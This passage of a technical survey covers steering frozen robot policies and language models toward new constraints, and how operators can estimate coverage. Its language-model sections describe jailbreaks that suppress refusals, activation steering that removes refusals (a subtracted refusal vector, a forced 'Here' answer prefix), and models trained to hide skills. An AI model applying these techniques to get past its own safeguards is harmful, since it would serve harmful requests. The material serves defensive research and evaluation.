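Two methods achieved most of this improvement with fewer resources. A critic trained on randomly placed zones brought CAST to 98%. Learning viability from logs of earlier runs, with no simulated continuations at decision time, gave 95%.

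The same approach worked on the simulated quadrotor, whose demonstrations were also split between two routes. The filter made the quadrotor crash in 56% of episodes, and it reached the goal in only 44%. CAST raised success to 68% and CAST-V to 93%.

On the can task, looking ahead sometimes lowered the success rate. In new tests with a pillar, success fell from 88% with CAST to 77% with CAST-V, and from 64% to 43% under a tight effort budget. The chunks CAST chose there were already viable, so preferring others that kept more options open only reduced progress.

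### Safe control authority

Moroncelli and Roveda define a measure of how much any selection rule could achieve by looking ahead. A frozen policy's safe control authority, W, is the highest probability with which such a rule can find a certified sample at each of the next ℓ decisions (or reach the goal first). It can be computed backward from W₀ = 1:

W_ℓ(s) = average, over batches of N samples, of the highest W_{ℓ−1}(next state) among the certified samples

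A batch with no certified sample counts as zero. The measure depends on the environment, the constraint, the frozen policy and N, but not on a critic.

W never decreases as the batch size N grows. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that, in every state, W approaches either 0 or 1 as N grows without limit. It approaches 1 only if the policy has a positive probability of producing a certified chunk from which it can keep going.

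Suppose a robot faces a blocked passage and can only continue safely by backing out. If the policy backs out in 5% of samples, a batch of eight samples includes that move 34% of the time, and a batch of 100 includes it 99.4% of the time. If the policy never backs out, the probability is zero for any batch size, even though the robot's motors can make the move. A filter or planner can supply the move, but only by going outside the policy's distribution.

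Exact zeros are uncommon in practice, so W may approach 1 in theory but stay close to 0 for any batch the robot has time to draw.

### Where the repertoire ran out

The tests that made certified chunks scarce show this limit most clearly. In one test, the robot had to fit a square nut onto a peg with a new pillar in the way. In 55.7% of the batches of eight chunks, no chunk was certified, and random scores then did about as well as the critic's scores.

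If the feasible fraction β were the same for every decision, it would be about 0.07, and a batch of 64 samples would contain no feasible ones less than 1% of the time. But if β were near zero for about half of the decisions, drawing 64 samples would hardly help.

On the can task, Moroncelli and Roveda made the moving obstacle larger:

| Obstacle radius | Filter, success | CAST, success | CAST, episodes with a violation |
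|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 56% | 86% | under 0.5% |
| 6 cm | 56% | 87% | under 0.5% |
| 9 cm | 50% | 81% | 6% |
| 12 cm | 34% | 55% | 32% |

The safety theorem covers only certified chunks, so the rise in violations doesn't contradict it. As empty batches became more common, the system fell back on the filter more often, and the filter's corrections did not always pass the check. In the square-nut tests with a moving obstacle, every CAST episode with a violation included an uncertified fallback. None of the 554 episodes in which CAST executed only certified chunks had a violation.

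A very tight energy budget for the quadrotor reversed the usual ranking of the methods. Almost no chunk fit the budget, and CAST never succeeded, while scaling down the thrust succeeded in 17% of flights. With a budget half a percentage point higher, CAST succeeded in 83% of flights and scaling in 58%.

### Searching the noise instead of sampling it

An operator who can't find a feasible action by random sampling may still be able to search for one. Chen, Ruan and Kingston search with policies that turn a noise vector into a chunk of actions in a single pass. They compute how a small change in the noise would affect the constraint violation, then adjust the noise to reduce the violation, for up to 32 noise vectors at once. A penalty keeps the length of each vector typical of Gaussian noise. Of the results that meet the constraint, the system uses the one that required the smallest change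 in noise.

They compared this with best-of-32 and with a projection that edits the chunk directly. The table shows results for policies without camera input on the first two tasks, and for a general-purpose robot model on the third. The first task is scored by how much of the target area the block covers, and the others by success rate. An episode with any violation scores zero.

| Task | No new constraint | Unsteered | Best-of-32 | Projection | Noise search |
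|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block around obstacles | 81 | 15 | 29 | 47 | 69 |
| Carrying a can upright past an obstacle | 98 | 6 | 12 | 90 | 90 |
| Ten tasks with a moving obstacle | 100 | 8 | 6 | 60 | 82 |

Best-of-32 failed in most episodes even though the frozen policy could produce suitable actions. Chen, Ruan and Kingston say that noise search still can't produce behavior far outside the training distribution, and that robots need a fail-safe for cases with no solution.

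On Moroncelli and Roveda's can task, their version of noise search succeeded in 26% to 59% of episodes, no better than a filter overall. Part of the difference from Chen, Ruan and Kingston's results is probably due to the frozen policies, since searching for an action that meets the constraint doesn't make an unreliable policy better at its task. Without any constraint, Moroncelli and Roveda's completed the task in only 56% of episodes, compared with 98% for Chen, Ruan and Kingston's.

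Projection did as well as noise search on the can task but much worse when pushing a block. Pushing requires precise contact, so small edits that are often harmless in free movement through the air can ruin a push.

*Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues, 2026) shifts the whole distribution of planned sequences instead of searching for a single solution. It multiplies the probability of each sequence Y by exp(−λ · Φ(Y)), where Φ measures how badly the sequence violates the constraints and is zero if it violates none. Feasible sequences therefore all get a factor of 1, and their relative probabilities don't change. As λ grows, the probability of a violation approaches zero, provided the frozen policy gives feasible sequences some probability.

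For instance, suppose that 0.1% of sequences are feasible and all others have Φ = 1. At λ = 6.9, about half of the new distribution is feasible, and at λ = 11.5 about 99% is. Sampling from that distribution is the difficult part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take random steps through the noise, with a push toward lower violation, but warn that a large λ makes the distribution harder to explore in a limited number of steps.

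Their controller sets λ automatically. It raises λ for the next decision if too many of the sequences it has just generated fail the check, and lowers it otherwise. When the policy can't produce a feasible sequence, λ rises to its upper limit without solving the problem. The controller then runs extra rounds of sampling and, if those also fail, takes the next input from its previous plan. That input is safe only if the plan passed the check, the robot has followed it accurately and the constraints haven't changed, as they would if a new obstacle appeared.

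### Actions from outside the policy

If neither sampling nor searching finds a suitable action, something other than the frozen policy must supply one. A safety filter is the simplest choice, and it works well when the edit is small and the policy can continue from the robot's new position. On the blocked route, ranking and then filtering succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 81% for plain CAST, because the edited action slid the robot along the edge of the zone.

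A planner doesn't depend on the behaviors a policy has learned, but it must be able to do the task itself. Moroncelli and Roveda tested MPPI, a planner that simulates hundreds of control sequences with a model of the robot's dynamics. Given a map and the goal, it succeeded in 91% of the wheeled robot's episodes. On the quadrotor, it succeeded in only 61%, and in 69% in preliminary tests without any new constraint. The planner looked two seconds ahead, so a better one might succeed much more often. Still, skills such as walking or fitting a nut onto a peg are hard to plan from scratch, which is why people train policies for them.

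A backup is a prepared maneuver, such as braking, that usually gives up progress on the task in exchange for safety. Moroncelli and Roveda tested braking as a backup when a pedestrian crossed the wheeled robot's path. When no chunk passed the check, one version of the system executed a filter's correction, even an uncertified one. The other continued the braking maneuver it had checked along with the last certified chunk. CAST's success rate was 60% with corrections and 81% with braking.

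Contacts with the pedestrian rose slightly with braking, from 0.7% to 1.3% of episodes, but they all happened after the robot had stopped. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks into a stationary robot. Stopping would not protect a vehicle on a railway crossing.

### What the simulations leave out

All of Moroncelli and Roveda's tests were simulated, and the controllers for the wheeled robot and the quadrotor normally had an exact model of the dynamics. To test the effect of an inaccurate model, they made the wheeled robot's actuators 30% weaker than the model assumed. CAST's success rate fell from 81% to 65%, and with the worst of three frozen policies the robot entered the forbidden zone in 38% of episodes. CAST-V, whose exact check now relied on wrong predictions, kept a success rate of 89%, with violations in 6.4% of episodes for the worst policy.

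In the manipulation tasks, CAST-V looked ahead by copying the complete state of the simulator, which can't be done with physical objects. It also needed about 35 seconds of computation per episode on the can task, compared with two for CAST. Viability learned from logs avoids both problems, but Moroncelli and Roveda tested it only on the wheeled robot and the quadrotor.

In their simulated tests of smaller image-based policies, Chen, Ruan and Kingston left the new obstacle out of the camera images because an unfamiliar object made the frozen policies perform worse. On a real robot, the obstacle would normally appear in the images, so steering would have to handle both the constraint and the policy's worse performance. The general-purpose model was less sensitive to this. With noise search, it succeeded in 80% to 90% of episodes whether or not the obstacle was visible.

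In their real-world test, a robot arm had to lift a block past an obstacle. Noise search succeeded in eight of ten trials, best-of-32 in four and the unsteered policy in two. This is encouraging, but with ten trials each, the difference between eight and four could easily be chance. They did not test projection on the real arm because it often took too long to compute.

In O'Mahoney and colleagues' larger hardware test, steering disturbed the robot's grasp. A simulation could easily fail to show this problem if its contact model allows grasps that would fail on a real robot.

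## Experiments with prompts and activation steering in language models

A language model that lacks a required behavior may only need a different prompt, whereas a robot that never learned a detour has to get one from another source. The strongest evidence that a few words can be enough comes from models that had largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Restoring refusals under attack

Ghosal and colleagues studied six open models that reason in text about an image before they answer. Training for this kind of reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. On Hades, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL but 69.07% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it.

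Their method, SafeThink, intervenes while the model is reasoning:

1. The model writes one reasoning step.
2. A safety model, Llama Guard 3, scores the reasoning so far on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the model continues. If it is lower, the system rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples three new candidates.

On the Hades benchmark, attack success against R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. The model's accuracy on MathVista, a set of math questions about images, barely changed, from 65.20% to 65.00%. On JailbreakV-28K, attack success against another model, LlamaV-o1, fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. Attack success also fell sharply on the other two benchmarks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The test was fairly strict, because an attack counted as successful if GPT-4 flagged any one of three sampled responses, and harmful content in the reasoning counted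 too.

The next table compares SafeThink with simpler defenses, averaged over models.

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Skipping the reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Always starting with "Let's think about safety first" | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

Two samples with the phrase achieved a result that 20 samples without it could not. The phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, why they are harmful, or how to decline them. This knowledge must come from the weights, so the model was already capable of the safe behavior but rarely produced it in the context the attack had created. Ghosal and colleagues call this a failure of conditional coverage.

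Two other results support this explanation. Phrases that interrupted the model without mentioning safety, such as "Wait, think again", left the score below the threshold, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the effect. Intervening in only the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. After a safe beginning, the model tended to continue safely without further intervention, which suggests that the attacks had mainly made safe beginnings rare.

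It is less clear how well the phrase would work against new attacks. Ghosal and colleagues found the phrase by showing GPT-4 unsafe reasoning, asking for short corrections, and testing its suggestions. The examples came from a validation set of 500, drawn from the same four benchmarks they later used to evaluate the method. The test examples were separate but involved the same kinds of attack, and no attacker had designed the prompts to get around this particular defense.

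Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 lowered accuracy on MathVista from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1. MathVista contains few questions that sound dangerous, so it can't show whether the method makes models refuse harmless questions about topics such as poisons.

### Prompting as conditioning

There is a theory of what prompts can and can't do. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from a network that learns to predict sequences from many different sources. The network isn't told which source produced a sequence. The best it can do is to average the sources' predictions, giving more weight to sources that fit the text so far:

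P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | source, text) · P(source | text)

A prompt is extra text at the beginning. It works by changing the weights, according to Bayes' rule:

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) · P(source)

If the required behavior matches one of the sources in the training data, a long enough prompt can make the network assign almost all probability to that source and predict nearly as well as possible. If the behavior needs a source to which training gave probability zero, no prompt can help an ideal predictor of this kind, for the same reason that reweighting can't raise an action's probability above zero if it starts at zero.

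Real networks only approximate this ideal, and for large language models it is hard to say what would count as a new source. A coin that lands heads 37.12% of the time isn't new to a network trained on thousands of coins with other biases.

Prompts can also fail when every part of the required behavior was in the training data. Suppose a network has learned to predict flips of coins whose bias is uniformly random. After k heads in n flips, its best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Now an operator wants it to predict sequences that each come from one of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time.

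After eight heads in ten flips, an ideal predictor for the new game would assign nearly all its probability to the 80% coin and predict heads with probability 0.80. The table shows how the old predictor responds to different prompts.

| Predictor | After 8 heads in 10 flips | After 2 heads in 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two coins | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Trained on random coins, no prompt | 0.75 | 0.25 |
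| Same, prompted with 3 heads and 3 tails | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Same, prompted with 5 heads and 1 tail | 0.78 | 0.44 |

A balanced prompt makes the old predictor treat the coin as fair, and an unbalanced one improves its predictions for one coin but worsens them for the other. The ideal predictor starts with all its probability on two biases, whereas the old one starts with probability spread over every possible bias. Flips in the prompt can only concentrate this distribution into a single peak, which narrows as the prompt gets longer. Genewein and colleagues prove that no prompt can split it into two peaks.

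### What soft prefixes and weight updates add

An ordinary prompt, or hard prompt, consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary. A soft prefix is a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to tokens. The operator trains these vectors by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen, and places them before the input.

Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer and a small LSTM (an older design) on flips of random coins, then tuned six-step prefixes for new coin-flip tasks. When the new task used a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the best soft prefix made both networks' predictions optimal. None of the 64 possible hard prompts, which are sequences of six actual flips, did as well.

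For the game with two coins, soft prefixes helped but did not reach the optimum, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Changing the weights reached it. In the transformer, LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to some weight matrices, was enough. But such changes can make the network worse at its original task, unless the operator keeps a copy of the old weights.

They also tuned soft prefixes for an untrained transformer with random weights. Its predictions came close to optimal for the two-coin game, but got worse quickly in sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. The theory doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network isn't a Bayesian predictor and soft prefixes put it into states that no tokens produce. The result makes success with a soft prefix harder to interpret, because much of the skill may have come from the tuning rather than the frozen weights.

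It is also unclear how far the two-coin limit applies to large language models. The small networks could receive only flips, whereas an operator can tell a language model in a sentence that the coin is one of two. A model trained on enough text about such problems may well behave accordingly. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor can interpret a prompt as a program and execute it exactly, although they consider their construction artificial.

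Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, found that what a prompt can make a transformer do depends on the transformer. They construct one that can approximate any function in a very broad class when given the right soft prompt. In effect, its weights contain a library of functions and the prompt selects one. But for a given single-layer transformer, they construct simple datasets that it can't reproduce with a prompt of any length.

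### Searching for a hard prompt

Most operators of commercial chatbots can only change the text of the prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on what changing the prompt can achieve with a fixed transformer.

One limit of prompting follows from counting the possible prompts and answers. If a model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one answer to a given question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10 prompts of ten tokens and 50,000^100 answers of 100 tokens, so prompts that short can't produce almost any of the possible answers. However, nearly all of the unreachable answers are gibberish, and we can't tell from this argument whether a particular useful answer is among them.

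They also show that, for a given model, adding a prompt hardly changes the average log-probability per token once the answer is long enough compared with the prompt. This is compatible with SafeThink, where a few words redirected a whole chain of reasoning. Suppose the phrase raises the probability of a safe first step from 0.0001 to 0.5 and doesn't change the probabilities of the later steps given that first step. The log-probability of the whole safe response rises by about 8.5, which is less than 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, even though the response is now 5,000 times as likely.

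As a prompt grows very long, the question makes up a smaller share of what the model attends to. Eventually the model gives nearly the same probability to a given answer for any two questions with the same length and last token. This result is a theorem, but the prompt length it requires depends on the model, so the effect may not occur at the lengths operators use.

Finding a good prompt is difficult too. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model perform a given task to a given standard. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time. An operator who has tried many prompts without success therefore has only weak evidence that no prompt would work.

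A prompt that works on the examples used to choose it may also fail on others. For any prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, with probability 1 − δ, the success rates on N examples and on new cases of the same kind differ by at most

(√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ))) / √N

For a five-token phrase, a vocabulary of 150,000 and SafeThink's 500 validation examples, the bound is about 1 at 95% confidence, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 53,000 examples. The bound is loose because it allows for a search through all possible phrases. If someone had picked the best of 20 phrases written down in advance, a standard bound would limit the difference to about 0.08. The procedure of Ghosal and colleagues was between these two cases, because they tested a limited set of phrases but generated them from the validation data. Neither bound applies to a new kind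 of attack.

### How activation steering works

An operator with access to a model's internals can also steer its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates this method as easy to reverse and fairly specific, meaning that it changes unrelated behavior very little.

The most common recipe uses pairs of examples, one that shows the target behavior and one that shows the opposite. For each pair, the operator records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, then averages the differences:

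v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

While the model is generating text, the system adds a multiple of this steering vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + α · v

A positive α pushes the model toward the behavior, and a negative one pushes it away. For example, if researchers derive a vector from harmful and harmless requests and subtract it, many models answer requests they would normally refuse.

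According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a Bayesian account in which prompting and steering have similar effects. Examples in a prompt add evidence for a concept, while a steering vector shifts the model's prior belief in it. If this account is right, steering could make an unlikely concept likely, much as SafeThink's phrase did.

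### Do steered activations match any prompt?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. A model with a finite vocabulary and context length can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces a particular set of activations, so the reachable activations are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A prompt could reproduce a steered activation only if that activation were exactly one of these points.

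In their proof, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces as a function of the model's weights. For common transformer designs, this function is real-analytic, which means that it equals a power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They find weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. With randomly initialized weights, an exact match therefore has probability zero, and by an earlier result, training for a finite number of steps doesn't change this.

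The argument applies to random vectors as well as vectors made from averaged differences. An attacker could choose a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

They also searched three small models for prompts that produce the same activations as steering. An inversion algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activations matched. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. Putting up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers in the prompt also failed to produce a match. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

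### Unreachable states and new skills

The theorem doesn't show that steering can give a model skills that no prompt could bring out, because it concerns exact equality between activations. It applies even to a vector so small that it never changes a word of the output. As with the filter that moved a robot by a millimeter, the importance of the change depends on what happens afterward.

Models can also reach the same behavior through different internal states, as Mishra and colleagues' own experiments show. They used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with forcing the models to begin their answers with the word "Here". The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

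| Model | No attack | Starting with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B with adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The last model had been trained to resist manipulation of its activations. Steering worked on it but the single word did not, so success with steering isn't evidence that a user who can only type would also succeed. Mishra and colleagues make this point about security, and it seems right. But a more elaborate prompt might have worked, and the ability to answer harmful questions was presumably already in the weights. They also scored responses by searching for typical refusal phrases, which doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

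Two limits of the theorem weaken the conclusion further. Computers store activations with finite precision, so exact matches may be possible in practice, although an experiment with a heavily rounded model found none. The theorem also doesn't rule out prompts whose activations come close to the steered ones, which could be enough to produce the same text.

### Which behaviors respond to steering

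Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. For each behavior, they built a vector from 200 examples and added it at the 15th layer. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses showed the behavior. The baseline is the same model prompted to show the behavior, without steering.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
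|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's general tendencies but can't supply knowledge. The prompting scores suggest a narrower conclusion, that one vector at one layer failed to bring out knowledge the model already had. The model plays Marie Curie well when asked, so the relevant knowledge must be in its weights. A low steering score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a behavior.

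As the steering strength α grew, ratings for the target behavior often rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. If these averages include the strongest settings, a carefully tuned vector would reduce relevance and coherence less.

An operator can't easily predict which steering vectors will work. The distance between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.045). Using more examples helped, and in a test with a vegan persona, more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

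### What steering costs

To use steering safely, an operator needs a setting that changes the target behavior and leaves other abilities mostly intact. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested how often such settings exist. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for a total of 56 combinations.

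For each combination, Raj chose the layer that gave the most control. Raj then chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks within a set limit, and tested this fixed setting on new data. A setting passed if the behavior still changed in the intended direction and the losses stayed within the limit, both with statistical confidence.

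| Allowed loss on each benchmark | Combinations with a usable setting at first | Passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The change in behavior usually held up, even under the strictest budget, where it held for 23 of the 24 settings. Most failures under that budget came from the limit on losses, and some of these may be statistical artifacts. If steering turned 4% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, the true loss would be zero, but the lower confidence bound would still be more than a percentage point below zero.

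Averaged across all settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer in a two-way choice by about 12 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

The 3-point budget did not cover abilities outside the three benchmarks. Under it, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but an operator who checked only the three benchmarks would have missed it.

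Raj also had the models write their own responses to 24 prompts per behavior, instead of choosing between two answers. Another language model rated how strongly each response showed the behavior, from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

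Steering changed sycophancy as intended. Steering toward refusal, which an operator with a new safety rule might try, did not increase refusals. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both increased it, as one would expect if steering made the answers less accurate. This is a reason for caution about Bas and Novak's finding that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting, since part of that increase could come from damage to the text.

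Other measurements suggest that steering affects more than the behavior it targets. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behavior affects others, for 67 behaviors on three models. It also cites earlier evidence that steering toward harmless compliance or a writing style can weaken refusals. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes the loss of ability under one type of steering to the added vector redirecting attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on.

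*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares prompting with activation steering methods on 15 measures of effectiveness and side effects. On both models tested, no activation steering method was more effective than prompting without also causing more side effects. The ranking of methods depends on how one combines the measures, but an operator who can write a prompt should probably try prompting first.

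Steering can also fail to combine behaviors that a model has separately. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) gives models two conflicting instruction files, of the kind agents use to describe skills, and finds that one file often determines the whole output. Steering could change which file determined the output but did not make the models follow both, and on Qwen3-4B stronger steering broke the text. The model did follow both sets of instructions when given one file with one example instead of two of each. As in the two-coin game, this kind of steering could not combine behaviors the model already had, but here a better prompt could.

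### Hidden skills and missing ones

All the language-model experiments above involve behavior that the models had probably learned in some form. The usual way of making a steering vector almost guarantees this, because it needs examples that the model already represents differently from their opposites. *Activation Flow* (2026) builds vectors from the model and a set of correct answers, without needing examples of the model showing the skill. But it tests them on models that researchers had trained to hide a skill, so those models already had the skill.

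The safety results are mostly about refusals. They support using a prompt when a jailbreak has suppressed a refusal, but provide little evidence about rules that a model needs specific knowledge or skill to follow. For example, a model that has never learned which drugs are dangerous together could be helped by a prompt that lists the interactions, but not by "Wait, think safely", which doesn't contain that information.

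To test whether steering can produce a skill that a model lacks, researchers would need to know that the skill was absent from the model's training data. The coin experiments come closest to this, since Genewein and colleagues chose all of the data. Researchers would also have to account for what the steering method itself learns. For each game, Genewein and colleagues tuned their soft prefixes on 256,000 sequences of coin flips, as many as they had used to train the networks.

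## How to detect that coverage is insufficient

Few operators know everything in a model's training data, so they usually have to judge from its behavior whether it can meet a new constraint. They can't calculate most of the theory's exact measures of coverage.

### What an operator can estimate

The concentrability coefficient compares the data with the best permitted policy, which nobody knows in advance. Steier suggests checking a candidate policy instead. The operator simulates the candidate with a learned model of the environment, then trains a classifier to tell its state-action pairs from the logged ones. The classifier's output gives each logged pair a weight w, an estimate of how much more often the candidate visits that pair than the log does. The weights determine an effective sample size:

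ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size (ESS) of 10,000 logged pairs is 10,000 if they all have the same weight, but 100 if just 100 of them share all the weight equally. Steier advises against deployment if the ESS is below 200 at any step. In an illustrative grid world, 5,000 episodes from a random policy give a trained policy an ESS of 74. Adding 200 episodes from the poorly covered areas raises it to 312.

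The thresholds are rules of thumb, and Steier notes that these estimates lack rigorous confidence intervals when the learner has to generalize between states. The ESS can also be high when coverage is poor. Suppose the candidate spends half of its time exactly as the log does and the other half in places the log never reaches. Every logged pair then has a weight of 0.5, so the ESS is perfect. An average weight well below 1 would reveal the problem, but only if the learned model correctly predicts that the candidate goes to those places.

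The coverage profile, the share of a comparator's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the comparator does, also can't be measured, because the comparator's probabilities are usually unknown. Chen and colleagues propose two tournaments for choosing among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). In the simpler one, the developer compares every pair of checkpoints on held-out examples and counts how often the rival gives an example at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count against any rival, and the developer picks the checkpoint with the lowest score. In their graph-reasoning experiment, the checkpoint chosen this way did better at best-of-N than the one chosen by relative entropy.

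For N = 100, the theorem bounds the winner's coverage profile at 1,000 by a constant times the sum of three terms: the best checkpoint's profile at 10, 0.1, and a term that shrinks with more examples. The second tournament removes the 0.1 with a correction estimated from the checkpoints' own responses, but it assumes that one checkpoint gives every possible response a probability close to the true one.

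A tournament can't show whether any checkpoint is good enough. If two checkpoints both give route B a probability of 0.00001 when its true share is 0.001, neither beats the other on those trips. A behavior absent from the held-out data has no effect on the result.

For pass/fail constraints, an operator can check coverage more directly. The comparator is the frozen policy conditioned on feasibility, so its coverage depends only on β, the probability that the frozen policy's output satisfies the constraints. The operator can estimate β by sampling from the frozen policy and measuring the fraction of outputs that pass.

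### Estimating the feasible fraction

Suppose an operator draws n independent samples in one situation and none of them meets the constraint. The probability of this result is (1 − β)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the largest β that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

β ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures, β could still be as high as 1%. With 20 samples, the number Ghosal and colleagues drew in their jailbreak test, it could be as high as 14%. An operator who wants to rule out best-of-100 needs far more than 100 failures, because at β = 0.01 a batch of 100 would contain a feasible sample 63% of the time. To show that a batch of N has at most a 10% chance of containing one, the operator needs about 28 · N failures in a row, or roughly 2,800 for N = 100.

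This calculation assumes a perfect check. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of infeasible samples and the behavior never occurs, about three of 300 samples still pass, and the operator concludes that β is around 1%. Subtracting the error rate works poorly for rare behavior. At β = 0.001, the pass rate is 1.1% instead of 1.0%, and telling these apart takes tens of thousands of samples. Having a person examine the samples that pass, about 11 out of 1,000 here, is usually cheaper. Wrong rejections make β look too low. If a safety classifier rejects every answer that names a drug, β will look like zero for a medical question that the model answers well.

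Plain sampling becomes impractical for probabilities between about 10^-5 and 10^-9, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by altering a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common. They then sample from the copy and correct for the change, so an output that the copy produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of runs, though the copy had to be trained first. If the copy produces the event in only one of several possible ways, the estimate will usually be too low.

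In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift the sampling budget toward partial outputs that look likely to end in the rare event.

The difference between probabilities of 10^-7 and 10^-9 hardly matters for best-of-N, because both are far too low. These methods are more useful for estimating how often a system that normally obeys a constraint will break it.

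### Testing situation by situation

Suppose β is 0.3 in 95% of situations and 0 in the other 5%. The average of 0.285 suggests that a small batch is enough, but selection always fails in the 5% of situations where β is 0.

An operator who draws one sample in each of 300 situations will see about 85 feasible samples, the same number as if β were 0.285 everywhere. With 20 samples in each situation, about 15 situations will have no feasible sample, whereas a uniform β of 0.285 would leave fewer than one on average. The operator can draw several hundred more samples in those 15 to see whether β is zero there or just small.

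The 3/n rule also applies to situations. If a robot handles 300 randomly chosen situations without failing, it could still fail in up to 1% of all situations, which would be ten failures a day if it meets 1,000 situations a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst cases will be before they occur. For each query, they measure the probability that the model shows an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities, using a rule from the statistics of extreme values. Under this rule, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is around 10^-4 among 100 queries and 10^-3 among 1,000, the exponent shrinks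 by a quarter each time, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is about 10^-1.7, or 2%.

Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

The same calculation could apply to 1 − β, the probability that a sample violates a new constraint, although Jones and colleagues did not test this. It should work best if the worst situations are more extreme versions of ordinary ones, such as narrower gaps between obstacles. If they are of a different kind and none appeared in the test, the test provides no data for forecasting them. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

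Operators can also search for bad situations, for instance by moving a simulated obstacle to wherever the fewest samples pass. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find cases too rare to matter in practice and still miss others.

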